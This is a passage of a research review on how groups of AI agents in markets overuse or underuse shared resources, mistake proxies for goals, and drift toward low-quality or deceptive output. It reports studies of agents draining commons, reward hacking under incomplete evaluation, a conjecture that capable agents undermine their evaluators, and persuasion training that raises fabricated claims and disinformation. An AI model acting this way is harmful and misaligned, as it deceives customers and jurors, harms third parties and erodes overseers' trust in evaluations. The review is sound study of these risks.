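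Much of the early failure in GovSim probably had little to do with incentives. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, ran the fishing scenario three times per model, and the same models passed and failed as in the original study. They also tested a newer small model, GPT-4o-mini, whose five copies emptied the lake in the first month by taking 20 tons each. Then they added a sentence to the prompt telling each agent the catch size above which the stock would shrink if everyone took that much. The model then lasted all twelve months and caught the full 120 tons per agent. The added sentence supplied a calculation but didn't change what the agents could gain from overfishing. So GPT-4o-mini apparently failed because it didn't work out what its catches would lead to, whereas the agents in the shared-service model act with full knowledge of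 the consequences.

Mixed groups did better when most of their members were careful. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four copies of DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, it took too much from the lake at first but cut back after the others objected. All three of these runs lasted the year. Groups with four GPT-4o-mini agents and one DeepSeek-V3 agent had usually emptied the lake before anyone could object.

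Newer models still have trouble when fish are scarce. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models from 2025 and 2026 in a harder version, where an agent that can't meet its need for seven fish a round drops out permanently. In a healthy lake, 52.5% of groups completed twelve rounds without losing an agent to hunger. When agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, the share rose to 75%. With 40 runs in each condition, that difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the benefit of self-government is plausible but unproven.

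Five agents need 35 fish a round. When the lake shrank until it could sustain only 28, no group without laws survived intact, and only 2.5% of groups with laws did. Agents often proposed expelling a member so that the rest could live on what remained, but they almost always voted the proposal down if its preview named the member to be expelled. Starting with a common store of 100 units raised that survival rate to 27.5%, mostly because the agents shared out the store and kept all five members.

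### Worse than selfishness requires

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues separated selfishness from shortsightedness more cleanly. In their simulation, four copies of one model each run a household with a battery and solar power, and all draw on a shared energy reserve at night. The researchers prompted each agent to keep up its own electricity service. They mentioned that heavy use can reduce what the whole group has later, but didn't ask the agent to protect the reserve.

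The four households together need 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve. When the reserve could refill by at least that much, copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept it healthy. When it could refill by at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, all three drained it, and over the run it averaged 39% to 58% below the level at which it refills fastest. The agents could have avoided this by switching off some appliances or contributing more of their daytime surplus.

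They also computed what purely selfish households would do. Households that valued service in the next round at 95% of service now would leave the reserve healthy, because they would need the energy later. At 90%, they would drain it about as far as the models did. So the models acted as if they were impatient as well as selfish, and did more damage than self-interest alone required. The exact percentages are less reliable than this contrast, because the computed households choose from a simplified set of strategies. Better planning should help in a market where shortsightedness is the main problem, but it wouldn't help the five agents in the shared-service model, who already plan well for themselves.

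### Using too little

A group can also lose income by sending too few requests. If each of the five agents in the model sent 6 requests, the group would earn 90 on each of 30 requests, or 2,700 in total. That is 900 below the best total and the same as the group would earn with 90 requests. Agents with an income objective wouldn't keep sending so few, because each could earn more by sending more. Underuse would therefore have some other cause, such as excessive caution.

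In Curvo and colleagues' replication, for example, groups of GPT-4o agents survived all three runs and never overfished, which gave them a perfect survival score. But each agent caught only 71 of the possible 120 tons, about two-fifths less than the lake could have supplied. DeepSeek-V3 agents survived equally well and caught 119 tons each.

Crowding can also leave a resource idle, even when every agent is trying to use it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs a round when it was working, and server B two. Server A had broken down and recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable. Each agent was instructed to finish its own job before a deadline and was given no group goal.

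Some groups never discovered that server A had recovered. In one set of tests, two models made 1,152 decisions without once trying it. When they were given a 69-word note explaining that A might recover, and the status report was in a more detailed format, one model tried A 58% of the time and the other 99%. The note changed their behaviour without any reward for exploring, so they had probably just taken the old report at face value. In general, though, testing a doubtful server has a positive externality that a self-interested agent may ignore, because the first agent to try it takes a risk and everyone else can learn from the result.

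The waste continued even after the agents knew that A was working. In the last round, nine jobs remained, and the servers could finish eight of them if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. All nine agents saw a record of a successful request at A. With four of the five models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, nearly every agent then chose A. Six jobs got done, three failed, and B sat idle. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many of its requests, about two-thirds, to the smaller server and finished 4.9 jobs on average.

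This is a coordination failure, because each agent's best choice depends on what the others choose. If eight agents pick A, the ninth has a 6 in 9 chance of succeeding there but is certain to succeed at B. But if all nine reason this way and pick B, only two succeed. No single choice is right for all nine, however well they reason, so some have to choose differently from the rest.

The crowding onto server A also differs from the tragedy of the commons. In the shared-service model, each agent profits from its extra requests, and the group can improve only if some agent gives up income. When nine agents choose A, none of them gains from the crowding, and an agent that switched to B would help both itself and the group. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that if the agents knew the capacities and the number of rivals, and each followed its own interest, each would choose randomly, with an 81% chance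 of picking A. They would finish 7.29 jobs on average, so pursuing their own success more skilfully would have brought the group closer to the maximum of eight.

Crowding doesn't always reduce the number of jobs finished. When only six jobs remained, or when the agents could try again in another round, they could all choose server A and still finish every job that the two servers could have finished.

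### Why copies of one model make both errors worse

The five agents in the shared-service model reach 20 requests each if they adjust one at a time. Suppose instead that they are copies of one program, all sending 12, and that they adjust simultaneously, each making its best reply to what the others did last time. All five go to 36, for a total of 180. Each request then loses 60, so every agent loses 2,160. In the next round, each sees that the others sent 144 requests and sends none. Each then responds to the idle service by sending 60, and the group keeps swinging between overload and idleness. A cleverer program might foresee this, but only if it considers that the others are about to do the same as itself.

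Ezaki and colleagues saw a small version of this with GPT-6 Luna. In a test where both servers worked normally, they showed the agents how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In each of the 12 groups, all 16 agents first went to server A, which turned ten away. Those ten all moved to B, which was idle but had room for only two, and left six places at A empty. The remaining eight then all went back to A. The jobs got done sooner when the researchers hid the request counts.

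Copies behave this way because identical inputs give them identical tendencies. Anthropic noticed the same thing in looser settings. When 30 agents built on one model started work on a video game together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code exactly the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated game where players can cooperate or betray each other, the agents all settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which cut everyone's reward. Thirty different people would also make mistakes, but some of them would overshoot while others held back, and the errors would partly cancel out. (Similarity can also help sellers who would like to keep prices up, as one of Anthropic's pricing games suggests.)

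Ezaki and colleagues provide the best evidence that sameness itself causes the harm. In a variation of the two-server test, they added a number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. All nine agents received the same number in some groups, while each received a different one in others. Both cases used the same set of numbers overall, so only the grouping differed.

| Average jobs finished, out of 8 | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
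|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The share of agents that chose server A barely differed between the last two columns. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it was 160 out of 216 when group members shared a number and 158 out of 216 when they didn't. An evaluator who tested the agents one at a time would have found almost no difference between the two arrangements, yet groups in one finished two more jobs than groups in the other. Numbering the agents doesn't work on every model. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers and kept choosing A, and it spread its requests only when explicit rules told agents with certain numbers to use B. All the agents were also told how many rivals they had, but that didn't solve the problem either.

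Increasing the variety of models in a market can backfire, according to *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026). In each round of its experiment, seven agents decided whether to use a resource that had room for only some of them. When there was room for fewer than half, groups of different models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than identical agents that each made an independent random choice. The random agents had an advantage, since Johnson set their probability of trying to use the resource to match the available room, and the language models were tiny by current standards. Identical agents that learned from experience did worst, because all seven could make the same choice at once. The risk of overload therefore depends on whether agents' choices rise and fall together, which can happen even with different programs if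 they form blocs that react alike, but which copies of one program can avoid if each makes its own random choice.

Small software details can determine which of these happens. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed agents on a circle and let each move forward, move back or stay after reading where the others were. Every group of GPT agents aligned when the positions were given as numerical summaries, and none did when the same positions were given as histograms. With Claude agents, the pattern was reversed at the stronger of two settings for the agents' influence on each other. A marketplace that redesigned its status page could therefore cause some of its agents to synchronize without changing any agent's instructions or pay.

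Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will be built on different companies' models. But it expects many agents in the same situation to act much more alike than people would.

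## Is the problem Goodhart's law, an externality, or both?

A loss can be a Goodhart effect, an externality, or both, depending on whose goal income is meant to represent. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the relationship between a proxy and its user's intended goal. An owner who wants only income therefore can't suffer a Goodhart effect from an accurate measure of income, however much the agent harms the neighbours.

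### Three cases

Suppose a snack shop's agent starts playing a jingle in the corridor. The jingle brings in $10 a day of extra profit and costs the accountants next door $30 a day in lost work. The shop's owner wants money and doesn't care about the accountants, so the bank balance correctly measures what the owner wants, and the agent has raised it. The accountants' loss is an externality, but there is no Goodhart failure between owner and agent.

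In another shop, the agent stops descaling the owner's coffee machine. This saves $20 a month and the coffee tastes the same, but the machine loses an extra $50 in value each month. The accounts don't show this extra loss because depreciation is a fixed amount each year. Nobody except the owner is worse off, so there is no externality. This is Goodhart's law, because booked income has risen while the owner has become poorer, by a method the owner would have rejected.

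Suppose the building's landlord wants to keep the shops that do the most good for everyone in the building, and renews the leases of those that earned the most. The landlord is a designer who uses income to measure contribution, so the shop with the jingle keeps its lease. The accountants' $30 is both an externality and what the landlord's measure leaves out.

We can separate the cases with a little algebra. Let M be the booked income that an action adds, h its effect on the owner that the books don't record, and e its effect on everyone else. The owner's real gain is M + h, and the change in total welfare is M + h + e. Booked income is therefore off by h for the owner and by h + e for a designer who cares about total welfare. If the books are accurate, h is zero and the designer's error is just e.

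| Action | Booked income (M) | Missed effect on owner (h) | Effect on others (e) | Owner's real gain | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the jingle for a day | +$10 | 0 | −$30 | +$10 | −$20 |
| Not descaling for a month | +$20 | −$50 | 0 | −$30 | −$30 |
| Refusing a refund | +$6 | −$4 | −$11 | +$2 | −$9 |

Refusing the refund involves both problems. The customer loses $6, the other shops lose $5 because buyers trust them less, and the owner loses $4 of business after the books close. The owner still comes out $2 ahead, so even an owner with perfect books would want the agent to refuse.

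The effect on others, e, also includes transfers. Suppose an agent wins 20 regular customers from the shop next door by selling an identical sandwich at the same price. It makes $40 more profit and the rival makes $40 less. Total welfare hasn't changed, but a landlord who ranks shops by income would credit the winner with a $40 contribution it didn't make. Income can be a bad measure of contribution even when no welfare is lost.

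Oliver Braganza, who studies proxy measures, argues in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that profit and consumption are only proxies for welfare. Market failure is therefore a proxy failure of the entire economy, in Braganza's view, and carbon taxes are one way to reduce it. This fairly describes a government that judges its policies by profit or consumption, but not a factory owner who pollutes for money, since that owner isn't mistaking profit for welfare.

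### A proxy that leaves things out

Both ideas also apply to the mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), in which a person relies on a robot to improve the world. The person values all L attributes of the world, but the robot's proxy covers only J of them, with J smaller than L. Resources are limited, so a state of the world is possible only if its cost, which increases with every attribute, stays within a limit. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world until its proxy score is as high as possible.

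Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Suppose one of them were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. This would raise its score, so it had not yet reached the highest score.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, x and y. True value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of an attribute costs twice as much as the one before. In a snack shop, x might be the speed of service, which brings in customers, and y the accuracy of allergen advice, which earns nothing. If both start at 3, an agent that cares only about speed could take the following path:

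| Speed (x) | Accuracy (y) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first, the agent uses spare resources and the total rises almost to its maximum of 6.64, which requires 3.32 of each attribute. After that, it can improve speed only by cutting accuracy. In the last step, it gives up one unit of accuracy for 0.08 of speed.

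The second theorem gives two conditions under which pursuing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below a chosen level, and keeps it there if the proxy score settles towards its maximum. The first is compactness, which here means roughly that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or leaves true value below the chosen level. This tends to hold when each further increase in an attribute adds less value or takes more resources. The second is that some attribute omitted from the proxy can fall low enough. If accuracy in the example had no minimum, the agent could keep cutting it forever to bring speed closer to its upper limit of 4.32.

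The model applies to a market if we count an effect as part of the proxy when it changes the agent's income, and as an omitted attribute when it doesn't. The arithmetic is the same whoever bears the omitted effects. The example illustrates Goodhart's law if y is the condition of the owner's coffee machine, because the owner bears the loss, and an externality if y is peace and quiet for the accountants, because they bear it instead. Neth's version explicitly allows this, because an attribute can be the well-being of a particular person. Neth also compares the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, where nobody represents the attributes that the proxy omits.

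Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has a single robot, which reaches the highest proxy score available, so it doesn't cover everything that happens among competing agents. In the shared-service model, five agents that all pursued income ended up with less of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems can explain how high income coexists with low welfare, but not how pursuing income can reduce it.

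### How much of the theorem survives criticism

People often state the result in a strong form. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation will trade arbitrarily large losses in whatever the proxy omits for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. Neth raises two objections that apply to this version.

The harm depends on the floors, which may not be low. Suppose the shop starts with only 2 units each of speed and accuracy, for a total of 4. The agent again finishes with 4.25 units of speed and no accuracy, but this time the total has gone up. Compactness holds in both examples, so compactness alone doesn't determine whether pursuing the proxy will do harm.

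Neth also objects that compactness excludes any measure of value that has a lowest possible level, because every state then meets some low enough standard and the set of acceptable states has no bounds. To show that compactness has little to do with the actual problem, Neth compresses the totals in the example into a range between 0 and 1 while keeping their order. The agent makes the same choices and ends in the same bad corner, but compactness no longer holds.

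The first theorem still holds despite both objections, and Neth adds two modest conditions to it. Under Minimal Balance, the best achievable state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor, so an agent that fully maximises the proxy will miss that state. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and any state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today's. Full maximisation then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The shop that starts at 3 and 3 meets this stronger condition, since no state without accurate advice is worth more than 4.25, but the shop that starts at 2 and 2 doesn't.

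Actual Balance seems likely to hold in a market where people already provide a lot of unpaid honesty and care, because there is something valuable to lose. It is less likely to hold in a market already full of cheats. In either case, the results describe where the agent ends up, not how quickly it gets there. A shop agent that stopped at 3.58 units of speed would have done almost as well as possible.

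Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to stop the agent from changing anything the proxy omits, which in the example would hold accuracy at 3 and produce a total of 6.58. The other is to keep updating the proxy so that it covers whatever matters most at the time, which works only if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. They prove that combining the remedies can lead to the best possible state. Neth replies that both require people to measure, or at least protect, what they left out of the proxy because it was hard to measure.

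Neth suggests stopping when things start getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. This requires someone to notice the decline, and in a market that person may not control the agent. The coffee machine's owner can stop the agent as soon as the damage becomes obvious, but the accountants who hear the jingle can't switch it off.

### The varieties of Goodhart's law

A measure can fail in ways other than leaving something out. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart's law, all of which can occur in a market of agents.

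In regressional Goodhart, the measure contains noise. Suppose skill and luck contribute equally to the differences in income among a hundred shop agents, and the top earner made $1,000 more than average. About $500 of that was probably luck, so its owner should expect it to beat the average by only about $500 next year. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable, because no measure is exact. It is also fairly harmless, since the top earner is still a better choice than an agent picked at random. The online post *Constructing Goodhart* points out that it is surprisingly hard to build a model in which pursuing a nearly correct proxy is worse than doing nothing. If the only flaw is random noise, pursuing the proxy harder still helps on average under a wide range of assumptions.

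The extremal variety occurs when an agent pushes the measure beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. Up to 100 sandwiches a day, higher sales might reliably mean that a shop is serving people well. At 300 a day, the fridge may no longer keep the sandwiches cold, so higher sales mean more sick customers.

In the causal variety of Goodhart's law, somebody changes the measure without changing whatever made it informative. Good service usually raises both a shop's bank balance and its long-term value. But an agent can also raise the balance on 31 December by paying December's supplier bills in January, which doesn't make the owner any richer.

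The adversarial variety requires another party with different goals. If an owner judges a buying agent by the discounts it gets, suppliers can raise their list prices and offer bigger discounts. Rewards can also create new ways to cheat. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cobra effects, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Braganza gives a better-documented example from colonial Hanoi, where the French government paid for rat tails as proof of dead rats. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, presumably because the catchers had left them alive to breed.

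These varieties of Goodhart's law are distinguished by why a measure stops working, not by who is harmed. Paying a bill late may harm a supplier who is short of cash, or it may harm only an owner who relied on the account balance.

### Failures among several agents

Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the list with five failures that involve more than one agent:

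| Failure | What happens | Market example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them didn't expect | Two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Bidders spend so much on winning a resource that they can't afford to use it well |
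| Adversarial optimisation | One agent exploits the gaps in another's understanding of the market | A trader buys shares to trick others into moving the price |
| Input spoofing and filtering | One agent feeds another false evidence or hides true evidence | A seller posts fake reviews |
| Goal co-option | One agent takes control of a system that another relies on | An intruder changes the reward of a rival's pricing program |

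Accidental steering can happen even if every agent behaves sensibly by itself. Suppose a wholesaler's delivery network breaks down above 100 orders an hour, and each of five agents places 25 an hour. An owner who tested up to four agents would see no problem, but all five together place 125 orders and the network fails. Manheim compares this to fleets in different regions that each watch only their local fish, while the total catch approaches the point at which the population collapses.

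Several rows of the table involve an externality, since one agent's orders or bids make things worse for the rest. But Manheim counts something as a failure only if an agent's behaviour hurts that agent's own results. Five shops that successfully kept sandwiches at $5.50 would therefore not appear in the table, even though their customers are worse off. The table is a useful list of ways agents can disappoint their owners, but it is much less complete on harm to other people.

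### Strong pay for measured tasks

Income objectives also distort how agents divide their effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem in human workers, whose pay affects both how much they work and what they work on. They begin with the debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and conversation, because the tests don't cover these.

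Suppose a shop worker does two tasks, selling and looking after the shop, and the employer can measure only sales. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the employer of a little more of each task, and let d be the amount of care the worker drops for each extra unit of selling. If the employer measures sales perfectly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best commission simplifies to

commission = B₁ − d × B₂.

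If an extra unit of selling is worth $10, a unit of care is worth $16 and d is one half, the best commission is 10 − 8 = $2. An employer who considered only sales would pay $10. If care were worth $24, the best commission would be −$2, so the employer should slightly discourage selling. If selling made care easier, as when a chat with a customer reveals a broken fridge, d would be negative and the commission should be more than $10.

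They also consider a task that the employer needs done but can't measure. In their example, a home builder's work is worthless without attention to detail. If the builder can move effort freely between tasks, any bonus for finishing on time draws all of it away from the details. The best contract then pays a fixed sum, even though the employer can measure lateness and the builder would respond to a bonus. This result assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus. Language-model agents seem to fit that assumption well, since they follow instructions without receiving a commission. An owner can tell an agent to run the shop well without scoring it on profit.

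The model also applies to the coffee machine. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when a firm owns an asset whose value it can't track, and needs its workers to take care of it, strong pay for output leads workers to neglect the asset. Giving the asset to the worker can solve this. They point out that fast-food franchisees, who benefit from the long-term value of their restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for profits or sales. Similarly, each agent in Baum's Hayek machine owned the puzzle while working on it and lost money if it left the puzzle in a bad state. A shop agent that doesn't own the coffee machine has no such stake in it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing the work, so the owner could instead give one agent the tasks that are easy to measure and another agent the rest. For example,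 an agent with a sales target could handle prices while one without a target answers questions about allergens.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI agents. An agent divides limited effort among N kinds of quality, but its evaluators check only K of them. A number λ, between 0 and 1, represents how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's real goals, which the agent has partly absorbed in training. The agent therefore gives each unchecked quality only 1 − λ of its true weight. Wang and Huang prove that the agent will put too little effort into the unchecked qualities whenever K is smaller than N and λ is above zero.

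The size of the problem depends heavily on λ. Suppose an agent divides 100 hours of computing between speed and accuracy, which matter equally, and the value of each is the square root of the hours spent on it. An even split gives a total value of 14.1. If evaluators check only speed and give it its true weight, an agent with λ = 0.8 spends about 96 hours on speed and 4 on accuracy, and the total falls to 11.8. With λ = 0.5, it spends 80 and 20 hours, and the total is 13.4. Training an agent to care moderately about accuracy can therefore recover most of the loss, even if evaluators still don't check accuracy.

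Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents use more tools, because every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Evaluators who can check two things per tool would cover at most 36% of them with 10 tools and 4% with 100. This is a good reason to expect gaps in evaluation but a weaker one to expect large losses, since many of the unchecked interactions may hardly matter. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to undermine the evaluation itself.

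Agents can have the wrong incentives even when their output is measured perfectly. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses language models to test Holmström's 1982 theory about teams that share their earnings. Suppose five agents with different owners split their income equally, and one of them could do a job that costs its owner $30 and brings in $100. Its owner would receive only $20, so the agent skips the job and the group misses a net gain of $70. The income is measured correctly, but most of the benefit from the job would go to the other owners, which is an externality inside the team.

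### What a better measure can fix

If every shop owner had perfect accounts, the agent with the coffee machine would start descaling it again, because the books would show that neglecting it costs $30 a month. The jingle would keep playing, because it would still earn $10 a day. The agents would keep refusing refunds, because each refusal would still leave the owner $2 ahead. Making the agents more loyal to their owners would have the same effect as better accounts.

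Competition also helps in only some of these cases. Braganza notes that a firm whose internal measures lead it to make useless products won't survive for long, so its managers have good reason to watch for proxy failure. That pressure helps protect the coffee machine but not the accountants. If the jingle draws customers away from quieter shops, competition may lead those shops to play jingles too.

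A corrective tax of $30 a day would stop the jingle, because the shop would lose $20 a day by playing it. The tax wouldn't help the owner of a neglected coffee machine. The landlord could either charge the shop $30 a day or subtract $30 a day from its income before deciding whose lease to renew. Both require the same estimate of the harm to the accountants, but the subtraction influences the shop only if its lease is at stake.

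Changing an agent's objective can reduce harm to others, if its owner allows the change. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports simulations in which some agents sharing a limited resource consistently refused to cut their requests and relied on others to cut theirs. Rewriting the agents' instructions reduced the waste but didn't eliminate it, which suggests that such groups may also need firm limits or coordination rules. An owner who profits from the extra requests would have little reason to rewrite the instructions.

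Agents that behave well alone may also behave worse in a group. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes research on models that Anthropic trained to follow a written set of principles called Claude's constitution. Organisations of several such agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. The research didn't establish that the single agents were perfectly aligned, so some of the ethical failures may have come from flaws in the individual agents rather than from how they worked together.

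## What happens to qualities that buyers do not pay for?

A shop agent that checks its allergen advice carefully may earn no more than one that guesses. The theorem on incomplete proxies implies that if an agent fully maximises income and could put the effort of checking into something that earns money, the accuracy of its advice will fall to the minimum. The theorem does not show how this would happen to an ordinary agent. Experiments have found three ways: a market can remove the agents that earn too little, developers can train a model on customers' choices, and an agent can rewrite its own instructions after losing a sale.

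### Selection without intent

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which no agent could have planned to cut quality. Each run began with 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer, right or wrong. One version of the market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no such fine but charged 1 unit for every token (a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one) that an agent wrote.

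Agents started with 1,000 units and dropped out when their balance fell below zero. To replace a bankrupt agent, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Sonnet rewrite its instructions "with variation". The agents never learned the payment rule or their own results, and they remembered nothing from earlier rounds. The rewriting prompt didn't mention the payment rule either.

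| Market | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

These are averages over ten runs of each version. The agents' accounts explain the collapse in the second row. An agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round, no matter how good its answers were. An agent that wrote fewer than 100 tokens made a profit even if it was always wrong. By the end, the surviving instructions included "Silence is mandatory" and "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder.

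Sonnet might tend to rewrite instructions in a particular direction, which would change the agents even if the market favoured none of them. The version without payments tests for this by removing two agents at random each round and replacing them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though with ten runs this could be chance. If the rise is real, rewriting alone tends to produce more careful agents, and fines account only for the difference between 67% and 94%. The effect of charging for tokens looks even larger by this comparison, because accuracy fell to 10% even though rewriting tended to raise it.

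Accuracy fell in the token market, even though nobody charged for it, because selection for short answers also reduced accuracy. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between tokens per answer and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Agents that wrote out the multiplication step by step were usually right, and agents that answered at once were usually wrong. The correlation was about as strong within each version of the market, so it comes from the model and not from how it was paid. The shop worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model neglects unmeasured tasks for a similar reason, but does so by choice.

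An unpriced quality can also survive, or even improve, if it accompanies something that raises income. A shop that cleans its fridge to stop food from spoiling will also make fewer customers sick. To predict how selection will affect honesty or care, an owner needs to know which paid-for traits go with them. These links are often much harder to guess than the link between showing your working and getting the sum right.

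The market's effect was visible only in which instructions survived. None of these agents decided to be careless, and their reasoning would have shown no plan to cheat. Making each agent more honest would not have helped much, because an honest agent that wrote 309 tokens would still have gone bankrupt.

The experiment is deliberately artificial. It used one model with its reasoning mode turned off, so all the working appeared in the text that the market charged for. The agents never traded with each other, and the researchers adjusted some settings in a pilot. Real customers would soon stop using a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that such agents are less likely to succeed where somebody checks the work, but note that many tasks go unchecked.

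### Training on what an audience likes

Developers can cause a similar loss by training a model to make sales. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for politicians and social media posts about news stories. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source text. The audience was 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, each with a short biography and all played by GPT-4o-mini. Each character read two messages and picked the product, candidate or post it preferred.

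El and Zou compared two training methods, neither of which rewards the model for telling the truth. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate whichever of its two messages won the majority's vote. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what each character thought of both messages, which gives it some information about why one of them won.

GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for several kinds of bad behaviour. The table gives the share of messages that it flagged, with the change relative to the untrained model in brackets:

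| Behaviour | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Disinformation in campaign speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| Disinformation in campaign speeches | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
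| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

The largest relative increase, 189%, is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. "Disinformation" here covers only numbers and other quantitative claims that aren't in the source. In one example, the trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article had given "at least 78". A harmless figure that a model had calculated itself would also count. The misrepresentation check was broader and caught, for instance, a pitch for a watch case "with its soft and flexible silicone material" when the product description hadn't mentioned silicone.

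Two of the results don't fit the bargain that the title suggests, in which models gain success through dishonesty. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by more than half, yet its pitches won only 50.08% of contests against those of the untrained model, practically a tie. Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer invented numbers. The outcome also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the audience members' biographies with basic facts such as age, education and income, misrepresentation and populist language still rose on average, but disinformation in speeches didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

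El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of product pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback. People chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, and the simulated buyers had preferred it by almost the same margin. The result is a little less certain than El and Zou's calculation suggests, because they treated all 925 choices as independent although the same people and products recurred. GPT-4o had flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches as misleading, against 2.3% before training, so most of the extra appeal must have come from something other than misleading claims.

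El and Zou checked GPT-4o's verdicts as a judge by hand on 20 messages for each kind of behaviour and mostly agreed with them, but 20 messages are too few to show that it can accurately measure rates of 1% to 5%. The models they tested, with eight billion parameters, are also far smaller than those companies would use to run a business in 2026. Larger models might be more accurate, or they might make false claims more convincingly.

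Training that rewards persuasion more directly has produced much larger effects, although again in small models. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), Qwen models with four and eight billion parameters prosecuted cases from historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Almost all of the prosecutor's reward came from increasing a simulated juror's reported probability of convicting. Against a stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. The trained models also fabricated more when they had to interest buyers in a house, a task they had not been trained on.

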